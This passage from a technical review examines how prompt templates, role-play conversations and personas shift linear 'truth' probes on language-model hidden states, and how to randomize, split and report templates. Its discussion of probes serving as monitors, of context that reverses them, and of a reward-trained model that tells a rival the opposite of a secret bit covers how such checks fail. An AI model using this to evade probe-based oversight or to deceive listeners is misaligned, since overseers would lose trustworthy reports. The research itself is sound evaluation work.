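| SNLI, hypotheses alone | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Even probes trained on hypotheses alone responded to relevant premises in the right direction. In Llama 2 7B, every probe that scored above chance, at any layer, was sensitive to the premises.

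They did much worse on the other demand. An E1 of about 1 means that a string of random characters typically changed the probability as much as the relevant premise did. These changes can be in either direction, so they may cancel out when averaged over many hypotheses but still make individual scores unreliable.

Training with premises lowered E1 and E2, partly because both scores are divided by the premise effect, which grew. On EntailmentBank, the average effect for supported hypotheses rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Multiplying E2 by these averages gives a crude estimate of how far an unrelated premise moves the probe's output, which is about 0.25 with or without premises in training. This suggests that the probe became more responsive to relevant text without becoming much less responsive to irrelevant text.

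The SNLI probe trained on hypotheses alone also handles negation poorly. It would typically score "The children are wet" higher after a statement that the water description is incorrect than after a statement that it is correct. The model was never given the picture, so stored information about the premise can't explain this. The probe may be responding to the topic that the premise and hypothesis share. Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe was affected by cues in SNLI hypotheses that give away the label without the premise.

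They also tested whether the direction affects the model's inference. For affirmed premises, they moved the states on the word "correct" and the following full stop backwards along the probe's direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B. Then they scored the hypothesis along the same direction. Supported hypotheses became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and contradicted ones became more probable.

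Supported and contradicted hypotheses moved in opposite directions, which we wouldn't expect if the altered states had merely leaked into the later tokens. The model must have combined the premise's position along the direction with its relation to the hypothesis. The effect was smaller for the logistic regression direction than for two others, including the difference between the average true and false states. The direction that classifies best may therefore not be the one that has the largest effect on the model.

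### Wrong answers in the prompt

Few-shot examples can make a false answer the likely continuation of a prompt. Burns and colleagues tested this by putting wrongly answered questions before their prompts. A model that imitates its context should then answer wrongly, even if it still represents the right answer internally. Most of their models were robust to the prefix, but the calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

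The scoring makes this result less convincing as evidence that the probe tracks truth or belief and correctly ignores a misleading speaker. CCS is scored on the better of its two readings, so if reversed verdicts had lowered its accuracy to 16.2%, the results would have shown 83.8%. The two methods also read different parts of the model. For UnifiedQA, CCS used the encoder, which processes the question, while the answer comes from the decoder.

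Farquhar and colleagues got the opposite result by giving the prompt a character with opinions. In their prompt, Alice is an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each review is followed by a statement of Alice's opinion, randomly set to positive or negative, and then by "I think it is" and a label. On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. CCS learned Alice's opinion consistently, whereas with "Banana" and "Shed" it had learned the word only from some random starts.

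The review's sentiment was still present in the states, which grouped first by Alice's opinion and then by sentiment within each group. T5-FLAN-XXL showed the same pattern clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times with emphasis.

These probes may detect something other than what Alice thinks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a feature recording whether the two label words match would give the same results. The probes could also be detecting whether the final speaker agrees with Alice, since the prompt says that people copy her.

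Another of their experiments with Alice removes the matching words. The task is to name the topic of a text, and the prompt contains examples that Alice has answered. She answers correctly except when the topic is "company", which she always gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. She hasn't yet answered for the last text, so there is no earlier label to match. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer for companies while doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the correct topic.

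This design also avoids the scoring problem in the misleading-prefix experiment. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other topics to decide which end of the direction meant "true", so a reversal on companies was visible.

### Words with new meanings

Examples in a prompt can also rearrange a model's representations of the things they mention. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a square grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of the words visited on a random walk across the grid. To predict the next word, the model had to infer which words were neighbours.

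They averaged each word's hidden states over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the top two PCA directions. With enough context, the plot took the shape of the grid. They measured the change with

E = Σ A_ij |h_i − h_j|²

where h_i is the average state of word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low E means that neighbours have similar states. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly.

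Some of this similarity could arise simply because neighbouring words follow each other in the list, so a state that contains information from the preceding token will come to resemble its neighbours.

The days-of-the-week experiment is more relevant to truth probes because the context conflicts with something the model already knows. When Park and colleagues arranged the days on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual weekly cycle stayed in the first two PCA directions and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order. A probe for the usual order could therefore keep working while the model's predictions followed a different one.

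### Conversations that reverse a probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a more disruptive change in Gemma 3 27B. They appended yes-or-no questions to a conversation, inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and read the hidden state on that word. They trained the probe on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to predict whether the answer was factual. The results use a margin:

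margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(other answer)]

The sum is over the questions. An offset cancels out of the margin, so only an interaction between the context and the answer can make the margin negative.

In a warm-up experiment, the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After two examples, the margin on generic questions became negative. The model's accuracy on them dropped from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give.

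Lampinen and colleagues then trained a new probe that included opposite-day inputs labelled by the facts. They applied it during two role-play conversations written elsewhere, one about the model's consciousness and one in which it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe's margin stayed positive on generic questions but turned negative on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

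| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

People disagree about whether language models are conscious, so the "factual" labels in that set are disputable. The reversal also appeared on the chakra questions, which are less ambiguous.

Further tests suggest that the model's role in the conversation matters. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin on questions about it, and a story about a language model becoming conscious changed the margin less than the conversations did. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange, in which the model criticized its earlier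 replies, undid much of the reversal, though the margin stayed below zero.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the states adapt to the role the model is playing, without a deeper change in its knowledge. They caution that they tested few conversations and that merely asking a question may affect the role. The 12-billion-parameter model showed similar but somewhat weaker effects, and the 4-billion-parameter model changed little.

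They also repeated the experiment with CCS, keeping the 70 of 100 runs that classified generic questions with at least 90% accuracy without a conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes fell below chance even on generic questions. CCS is therefore less robust to context than the UnifiedQA result suggested.

### Personas with outdated beliefs

If role-play alone could reverse a truth probe's output, a persona with outdated beliefs should do it easily. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 historical personas, including Darwin. For each persona, they collected false statements the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether, and false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. They used a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements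 without a persona.

With a persona prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in every test, yet its truth scores for the character's false beliefs changed little. Putting up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt had a similarly small effect. Still, for all 15 personas, persona prompts lowered the scores of falsehoods the character believes less than those of falsehoods the character rejects.

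The contrast with Lampinen and colleagues has several possible causes. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, where the persona isn't speaking, but the results were similar when they moved the statements to the model's turn. The difference in contexts may matter more, since a biography mostly establishes who is speaking, whereas the model's earlier turns in the chakra conversation already contained unusual claims about the topic. A persona prompt may also act as an explicit pretence, like the science-fiction stories. The two studies also trained their probes on different inputs, one on whole statements and the other on "Yes" and "No".

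### Two readings of a truth direction

These results have two possible interpretations. The model may have a stable direction for truth, with context disturbing the scores along it, or the direction may always have represented "true according to this text". Without context, a statement's truth in the text and its truth in the world usually agree, so researchers can't determine from the training data which of the two the probe has learned.

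The text-relative reading explains why Schouten and colleagues' probes responded to premises even though they hadn't been trained on any, and why moving a premise along the direction changed the hypothesis. It also fits the selective reversal in conversations, because a general disturbance should have affected the generic questions too and wouldn't have followed the two sides of an argument. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines how probes trained on factual statements perform on questions about a passage and on summaries, and notes that faithfully following a false passage is acceptable in these tasks but not in a test of factual correctness. According to Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, whose own work appears below, the probes transferred to these tasks, as the text-relative reading would predict.

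But disturbance also affects the scores. Random characters moved them, and "true according to this text" can't explain that, because random characters contain no claims. The text-relative reading also doesn't easily fit the story results, unless the model treats a question asked after a story as outside the fiction. "True according to the current speaker" fits the results for the stories and the argument better. It also fits the opposite-day results, because someone playing that game still knows the real answers, while the speaker in the chakra conversation seems to have adopted new ones. The small effect of personas counts against this reading, since Darwin did accept the statements in question.

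Measuring how far context rotates the truth direction might seem to settle the matter. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, did this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they instructed the model once to support it and once to refute it, and took the difference between the two last-token states as the statement's truth vector:

v = s · (h_support − h_refute), where s = 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false

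Adding a relevant passage rotated v. The versions with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge rotated v more than passages that agreed with it.

However, the same s appears in both versions, so it cancels out of the angle. The angles would be the same if every statement were given a random truth label. They show how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim, which is an effect of the instruction, but not whether the direction that separates true statements from false ones has moved.

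Jayabahu's game gives clearer evidence, because the true answer and the expected answer can differ. Reward training taught Gemma 2 9B to tell an ally the secret bit and a rival the opposite. At the final layer, a probe for the true bit trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's score does not show that the model's representation of the truth had reversed.

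So the two readings are compatible. The states contained a direction that tracked the true bit with both listeners, but training on allies alone produced a probe that followed the expected answer with rivals. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled ones from rivals, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also stated the bit, and the probe may have found a stored copy of it. A model that has to recall a fact might not store it in a form that a probe can read as easily.

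Retraining a probe in each context can even create an apparent reversal. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 variants of a system prompt and trained a new probe for each, using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained under a separate reference prompt and left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same trials, although both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies.

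This can't explain the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found, because they used the same probe throughout each conversation. Their probe was trained on opposite-day examples, but not on conversations in which the model's own earlier replies had led it to a false position. Adding such conversations to the training data, with labels based on the facts, would test whether a stable direction also exists in them. If the new probe still reversed on conversations and topics it hadn't seen, the text-relative reading would be much harder to reject.

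## Choosing, randomizing and reporting templates

The templates that an experiment needs depend on what the researcher wants to claim. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, made this argument about tests of models' own answers. They compared 20 language models on 39 tasks with many rewordings of each instruction, and the ranking of the models often changed with the wording. They argue that a developer who builds one fixed prompt into a product should compare models by their best prompt, while someone interested in robustness should average over many. A similar choice applies to probes:

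| Claim | Templates needed | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| This monitor works on the inputs it will receive | the one deployed template | score on new content in that template |
| This model represents the property, however one words the prompt | a sample of varied templates | mean, spread and worst score across templates |
| This probe detects the property and not the layout | every layout with every label | score for each combination |

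If all of a monitor's inputs arrive in one format, its score in other formats doesn't matter. The developer can try several templates, keep the best, and measure its score on fresh data. This score holds only for that exact format, so the developer should repeat the test if a software update changes the system prompt or the markup.

Results from one template only weakly support a general claim about a model. The researcher also has to choose between the same-template and unseen-template tests described earlier. A claim about what the probe detects needs the crossed design from the benchmark experiments, because adding templates doesn't help if they all pair the same layout with the same label.

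### Writing a varied set

Templates can differ in wording, layout, answer words and markup. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) build layouts from six components, including the capitalization of words such as "Question", the punctuation after them and the numbering style of the options. Each component has 4 to 16 possible values, which gives at least 4⁶ = 4,096 layouts for a multiple-choice task. Prompts with solved examples also need a separator between the examples. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only this separator can shift a model's accuracy by 30 points.

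A language model can write the different wordings of a template. Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to produce about 5,000 paraphrases and checked them by hand, accepting 90% for one benchmark and 84% for another. Including the faulty paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of the models, so they consider manual checking unnecessary. That conclusion applies to their rankings, which used the average score, the best score or a combination of the two. Researchers who report the worst score should still check their paraphrases, because a single faulty paraphrase could determine that score.

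Researchers need to vary answer words deliberately. If "True" is always the right answer for a true statement, a probe on the token before the answer may detect that the model is about to write "True", not that the statement is true. Asking "Is this statement false?" in half of the templates separates the statement's truth from the answer word, because the right answer for a true statement is then "No".

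The template must be independent of the label. The simplest way to do this is to put every piece of content into every template. If that takes too much computation, the researcher can shuffle the positive and negative examples separately and divide each group evenly among the templates. With 900 of each and nine templates, every template gets 100 positives and 100 negatives. Assigning each example to a template independently at random would make the template independent of the label on average, but templates with few examples could still end up with an uneven mix of labels.

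### Splitting by content and by template

When the same content appears in several templates, an ordinary random split puts some versions of it in the training data and others in the test data. A probe could then recognize the content. There are four possible combinations:

| | Template used in training | New template |
|---|---|---|
| **Content used in training** | measures fit, not generalization | tests the template, but the probe may recognize the content |
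| **New content** | tests generalization to new content | tests both |

Only the last cell supports a claim about new inputs in new wording, and filling it leaves some data unused. With 1,000 contents and nine templates, training on 800 contents in six templates uses 4,800 hidden states, and testing on the other 200 contents in the other three templates uses 600. The remaining 3,600 states belong to the mixed cells. Rotating the template groups lets every template serve once as a test template.

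Recent probing studies split their data by content. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes many states from each chain of thought and keeps all states from one question in the same fold, because those states are strongly correlated. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also groups its folds by question, and reports that ungrouped folds changed the results by at most two percentage points. Leakage was small in that experiment, but it could be larger where content is more closely tied to the label.

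Every choice that uses the data also has to keep the training, validation and test sets separate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* fits the standardization and 16-component PCA of its states on the training fold only. The layer, threshold and template should be chosen on validation data. If the claim concerns new templates, the validation data should also use templates that appear in neither the training nor the test data.

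Centring is a partial exception, because it needs a batch of inputs in the new template. The paper should report the size of that batch.

### How uncertain is the average?

CCS gives a convenient example, with its mean accuracy of 71.2% and standard deviation of 3.2 points across about nine templates. Suppose the templates are a random sample from all the templates of interest, and their scores follow a normal distribution. A score from a single template then has a 95% margin of

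1.96 × 3.2 ≈ 6.3 points

A researcher who found 71% with one template could say only that the average over templates probably lies between 65% and 77%. Even that range relies on the spread of 3.2 points from someone else's experiment, because the researcher can't estimate the spread from one score.

With nine templates, the standard error of the mean is 3.2 / √9 ≈ 1.07 points, and the margin falls to about 2.1. This treats the standard deviation as known. If it is estimated from the same nine scores, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.31, from the t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, and the margin is about 2.5.

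The limited number of test examples adds a separate error. At 71% accuracy with 400 examples, the standard error is

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 400) ≈ 2.3 points

which gives a margin of about 4.4. If all the templates use the same 400 examples, and hard examples are hard in any wording, this error doesn't shrink as the researcher adds templates. The table combines the two errors by adding their squares and taking the square root.

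| Templates | Shared test examples | Standard error from templates | Standard error from examples | Combined 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 9 | 400 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1,600 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

Going from one template to nine is worthwhile, but going from nine to 100 helps much less than collecting more examples. The combined margins are somewhat too wide if different examples fail under different templates, because that part of the error averages out and is already included in the spread.

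Comparing two probes can take fewer templates if both use the same ones, because the researcher can subtract their scores within each template, which removes whatever makes a template hard for both. For example, if each probe's scores have a standard deviation of 3.2 points across templates and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of 3.2 × √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 2.0 points.

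The worst score should always be reported with the number of templates tested, because testing more templates tends to give a lower minimum for the same probe. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the worst of nine will be about 4.8 points below the mean on average, and the worst of 100 about 8.0 points below. The 5th percentile doesn't have this problem, but estimating it takes many templates.

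### Families of templates

The calculation applies only to the kind of template in the sample. If all nine templates are short questions placed after a statement, their spread shows how much such questions differ from one another, but gives no information about system prompts or plain-text dialogues. Randomly assigning content to the nine templates prevents a link between template and label, but it doesn't extend the result to kinds of template the researcher left out.

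Suppose that families of templates differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that templates within a family differ by 3.2. With F families and T templates in total, divided equally among them, the standard error of the mean is

√(4² / F + 3.2² / T)

| Nine templates from | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| one family | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| three families, three from each | 2.5 | 5.0 |
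| nine families, one from each | 1.7 | 3.3 |

A researcher who sampled only one family would see the spread of 3.2 and calculate a margin of 2.1 instead of 8.1. The 4 points are an assumption, and estimating the real figure requires at least two families.

A different family of templates can also introduce a new direction. In the two-coordinate example, any number of templates like B, which only shift the states, would support a probe on the first coordinate. Testing on a held-out template from the same family would confirm the probe, but it would fail on template C.

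*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports a case where probes trained on one sentence frame failed on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same form from layer 4 onward. On statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked true statements below false ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both forms. The word "not" changes the meaning as well as the frame, so this isn't a pure change of template. But randomizing the cities within the first frame would not have revealed the failure.

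Holding out combinations of layout components tests generalization only within one family of templates. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models on some combinations and tested them on others, such as a separator and a numbering style that had each appeared in training but never together. Holding out combinations hardly affected accuracy or robustness, but they caution that their fine-tuning hadn't reliably improved robustness in the first place, so there was little benefit to lose. A stricter test would leave all system prompts, all plain-text dialogues or all questions that ask about falsehood out of training.

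### Adapting multi-prompt evaluation to probes

Mizrahi and colleagues define three summary scores. MaxP is the score under the best template, and AvgP is the mean over all templates. The combined performance score is

CPS = MaxP × [1 − (MaxP − AvgP)]

A probe with a best score of 0.90 and a mean of 0.80 has a CPS of 0.81. A probe with a best score of 0.85 and a mean of 0.84 has a CPS of about 0.84, so the more consistent probe ranks higher. MaxP suits a fixed monitor if new data confirm the score of the chosen template. AvgP suits a claim about the model. None of the three measures gives the worst case, so researchers have to report it separately.

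The spreads in these studies don't predict how much a probe will vary. Part of the spread comes from how researchers score the models' answers. For Gemma 2 9B, Seleznyov and colleagues found an average standard deviation across formats of 16 points when the model wrote its answer, but 1.5 points when they compared the probabilities of the answer options. A written answer can be marked wrong because its form is unexpected, which can't happen with a probe because it always returns a score.

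Experiments on larger models still need to test several templates. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that prompt sensitivity persists in larger models, and cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B. Seleznyov and colleagues found much smaller gaps in more recent large models, averaging 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 over ten tasks, but the gap still reached 8 to 10 points on individual tasks.

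Running every example in every template can be expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval to estimate the distribution of scores from a small part of the full table. Let Y_ij be 1 if the model answers example j correctly under template i, and 0 otherwise. The simplest version assumes that

P(Y_ij = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − β_j)))

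Here θ_i is high for a template that works well, and β_j is high for a difficult example. This is the Rasch model, which educational researchers use to score tests when students have answered different questions. PromptEval estimates θ and β from the available results, fills in the missing results with predicted probabilities, and averages over the examples to get each template's score. Its sampling procedure tests every template on about the same number of examples and every example with about the same number of templates.

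PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of performance across 100 templates on MMLU's exam questions, using only as many evaluations as running two templates in full. The median was easier to estimate than the extremes. Maia Polo and colleagues also found that different models didn't consistently do better with the same templates. Someone comparing probes on two models therefore shouldn't choose a template using one model and assume that it suits the other.

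For probes, most of the computation goes into running the model to obtain the hidden states. With 100 templates and 400 examples, a full table takes 40,000 runs. Limiting this to the equivalent of two full templates leaves 800 runs, so each template gets eight examples and each example appears in two templates. That could be enough to test one fixed probe, although Maia Polo and colleagues validated the method only on model answers and on scores from a model acting as a judge. Eight examples are far too few to train a new probe for each template. They also make centring unreliable, because the error in an average over eight random examples typically shifts the threshold by 1/√8, or about 35%, of the standard deviation of the probe's scores.

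The Rasch model also needs a change, because a template can raise a probe's scores for all contents. The probe is then right more often on positive examples and less often on negative ones, but a single θ_i can only make both groups easier or both harder. Under template B, the probe labelled everything "true". If six of the eight sampled statements were true, the observed accuracy would be 75% instead of the real 50%. Researchers can avoid this by sampling equal numbers of positives and negatives for each template and fitting a separate θ_i for each label. AUROC compares pairs of examples, so a model of individual correct answers doesn't estimate it directly.

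Average accuracy doesn't show whether templates agree on individual inputs. A probe that scores 80% under every template may fail on the same 20% of examples each time or on a different 20%. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes a measure of how much a model's answers to the same input differ across equivalent prompts. A simple version for probes is the share of template pairs that give an example different labels. If six of nine templates give "true" and three give "false", 18 of the 36 pairs disagree, so the score is 0.5.

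### Reducing template sensitivity

A researcher can try to make a probe more stable in several ways:

| Remedy | What it can correct | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores over templates | errors that differ between templates | one run per template; no template with extreme scores |
| Training on varied templates | reliance on a direction that only some templates share | both labels in every template; a direction that works across templates |
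| Per-template centring | an offset | a batch with a known or stable mix of labels |
| Cluster normalization | shifts from an unknown distracting feature | pairs of opposite answers; clusters that match the distraction and not the label |

Seleznyov and colleagues compared related methods on the answers of eight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using 52 tasks and ten formats. Batch calibration, which subtracts each label's average log-probability over a batch, is the closest counterpart to centring. It significantly reduced the gap between the best and worst formats for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all eight. When they changed the data so that 90% of the examples had the same label, batch calibration degraded more than the other methods.

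Averaging the label probabilities over several formats reduced the gap for four models but lowered accuracy, because a single bad format could distort the average. With GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, a majority vote reduced the gap in 19 of 20 cases without lowering average accuracy. A single template can also distort the average score of a linear probe. If three templates give scores of 1, 1 and −5, the average is −1 and the label is negative, whereas a majority vote would make it positive. Averaging the hidden states before applying the probe doesn't help, because it gives the same score.

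Fine-tuning the models on varied formats greatly improved accuracy but reduced the gap for only one of the eight models. By contrast, *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) reports that training on varied prompts substantially improved stability when models label table columns. It covers one task, so the benefit may depend on the task or the training details. Neither result transfers directly to probes, because training a probe leaves the model's states unchanged. The experiments with pirate and poet styles suggest that adding varied inputs can help probes somewhat.

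### Cluster normalization

Centring requires the researcher to know which template, or which distracting word, each input contains. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed a method for when this is unknown. It uses the same pairs of opposite answers as CCS and takes four steps:

1. Average the two hidden states of each pair, which should largely cancel the difference between a right and a wrong answer.
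2. Group the pairs by these averages with a clustering algorithm.
3. Within each cluster, standardize the states for the two answers separately.
4. Train the unsupervised probe on the standardized states.

Suppose the difference between the two states in a pair is 1 for a positive film review and −1 for a negative one. The word "Banana" adds 2 to this difference, and "Shed" subtracts 2, so the values are 3 and 1 with "Banana" and −1 and −3 with "Shed". An unsupervised method that splits these values at 0 separates the reviews by word instead of sentiment. If the reviews are first clustered and the clusters match the words, subtracting each cluster's average leaves 1 and −1 in both clusters, and the same split then separates the reviews by sentiment. As with ordinary centring, this fails if the word is correlated with the label.

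Laurito and colleagues repeated the random-word and Alice experiments of Farquhar and colleagues on Mistral-7B. They also compared three templates on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims. The table gives average accuracy.

| Experiment | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
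| Default template | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| "Literal" template | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| "Professor" template | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Clustering helped greatly against the random words but didn't reduce the differences between templates. Laurito and colleagues explain that the prompt changes the knowledge feature itself, and that there was no distracting feature to remove. But the supervised probe, which was trained with labels, reached 0.81 under all three templates, so the answer was equally readable in each. The longer instructions may just have made truth more prominent relative to other differences, which matters for a method that doesn't use labels.

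The experiment also trained separate probes for each template, so the clustering had no mixed templates to separate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether cluster normalization would help with a dataset that mixes templates without recording them. When the researcher knows the template of each input, per-template centring is simpler and doesn't depend on finding the right clusters.

The replication also weakens some of the earlier evidence. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes picked up Alice's stated opinion, but most still failed to find the sentiment. In the experiment where Alice always mislabels companies, Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original failure on any of three models. Both ordinary CCS and their own method were highly accurate.

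### What to record

Other researchers need the exact input to reproduce a hidden state. A template's name or a list of chat messages isn't enough, because software converts either one into tokens using settings that may change. The manual for lm-evaluation-harness lists options for the system instruction and a prefix for the model's reply, separate from the textual format and the chat template, so a record should cover all four.

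Hugging Face's guide describes settings that can change which token comes last, even when the messages stay the same. By default, the company's text-generation pipeline adds an assistant header. But if the last message is from the assistant, the pipeline treats it as the start of a reply and removes the end-of-turn marker. A researcher who inserts a sentence in the assistant's turn and reads the last token may therefore get the sentence's last word with one piece of code and a marker with another.

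For models with a reasoning mode, putting text in the ordinary reply field closes the reasoning block, while putting it in the reasoning field leaves the block open. The guide doesn't discuss default system prompts, so researchers have to look for one in the rendered string. Saving the token ids records both the state of the reasoning block and any default system prompt.

The next table applies a checklist to Laurito and colleagues' comparison of three templates, using the main text of the paper.

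| Item to record | Laurito and colleagues' template experiment |
|---|---|
| Exact rendered string | wording printed with slots for the question and answer; no fully rendered input |
| Token ids | none given |
| Model and tokenizer version | "Mistral-7B", without a revision |
| System prompt, including any default | none printed |
| Chat markup and assistant header | none printed; no statement that the software added none |
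| Thinking mode | doesn't apply to this model |
| Layer and token position | layer 24, final token, after "True" or "False" |
| Templates used | default, "literal" and "professor" |
| Templates tried and discarded | none mentioned |
| Assignment and split | separate probes for each template; 70% training, 30% test |
| Centring | by cluster in training; over the whole test set in testing |
| Scores for each template | mean accuracy for each; a plot of the individual CCS runs |

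The paper reports more detail than many others do, and its public code may fill some of the gaps. The missing model version matters most, because Mistral-7B has a base version and an instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version uses special markers around the user's message. If the software added these markers, the final token could be a closing marker instead of the answer word.
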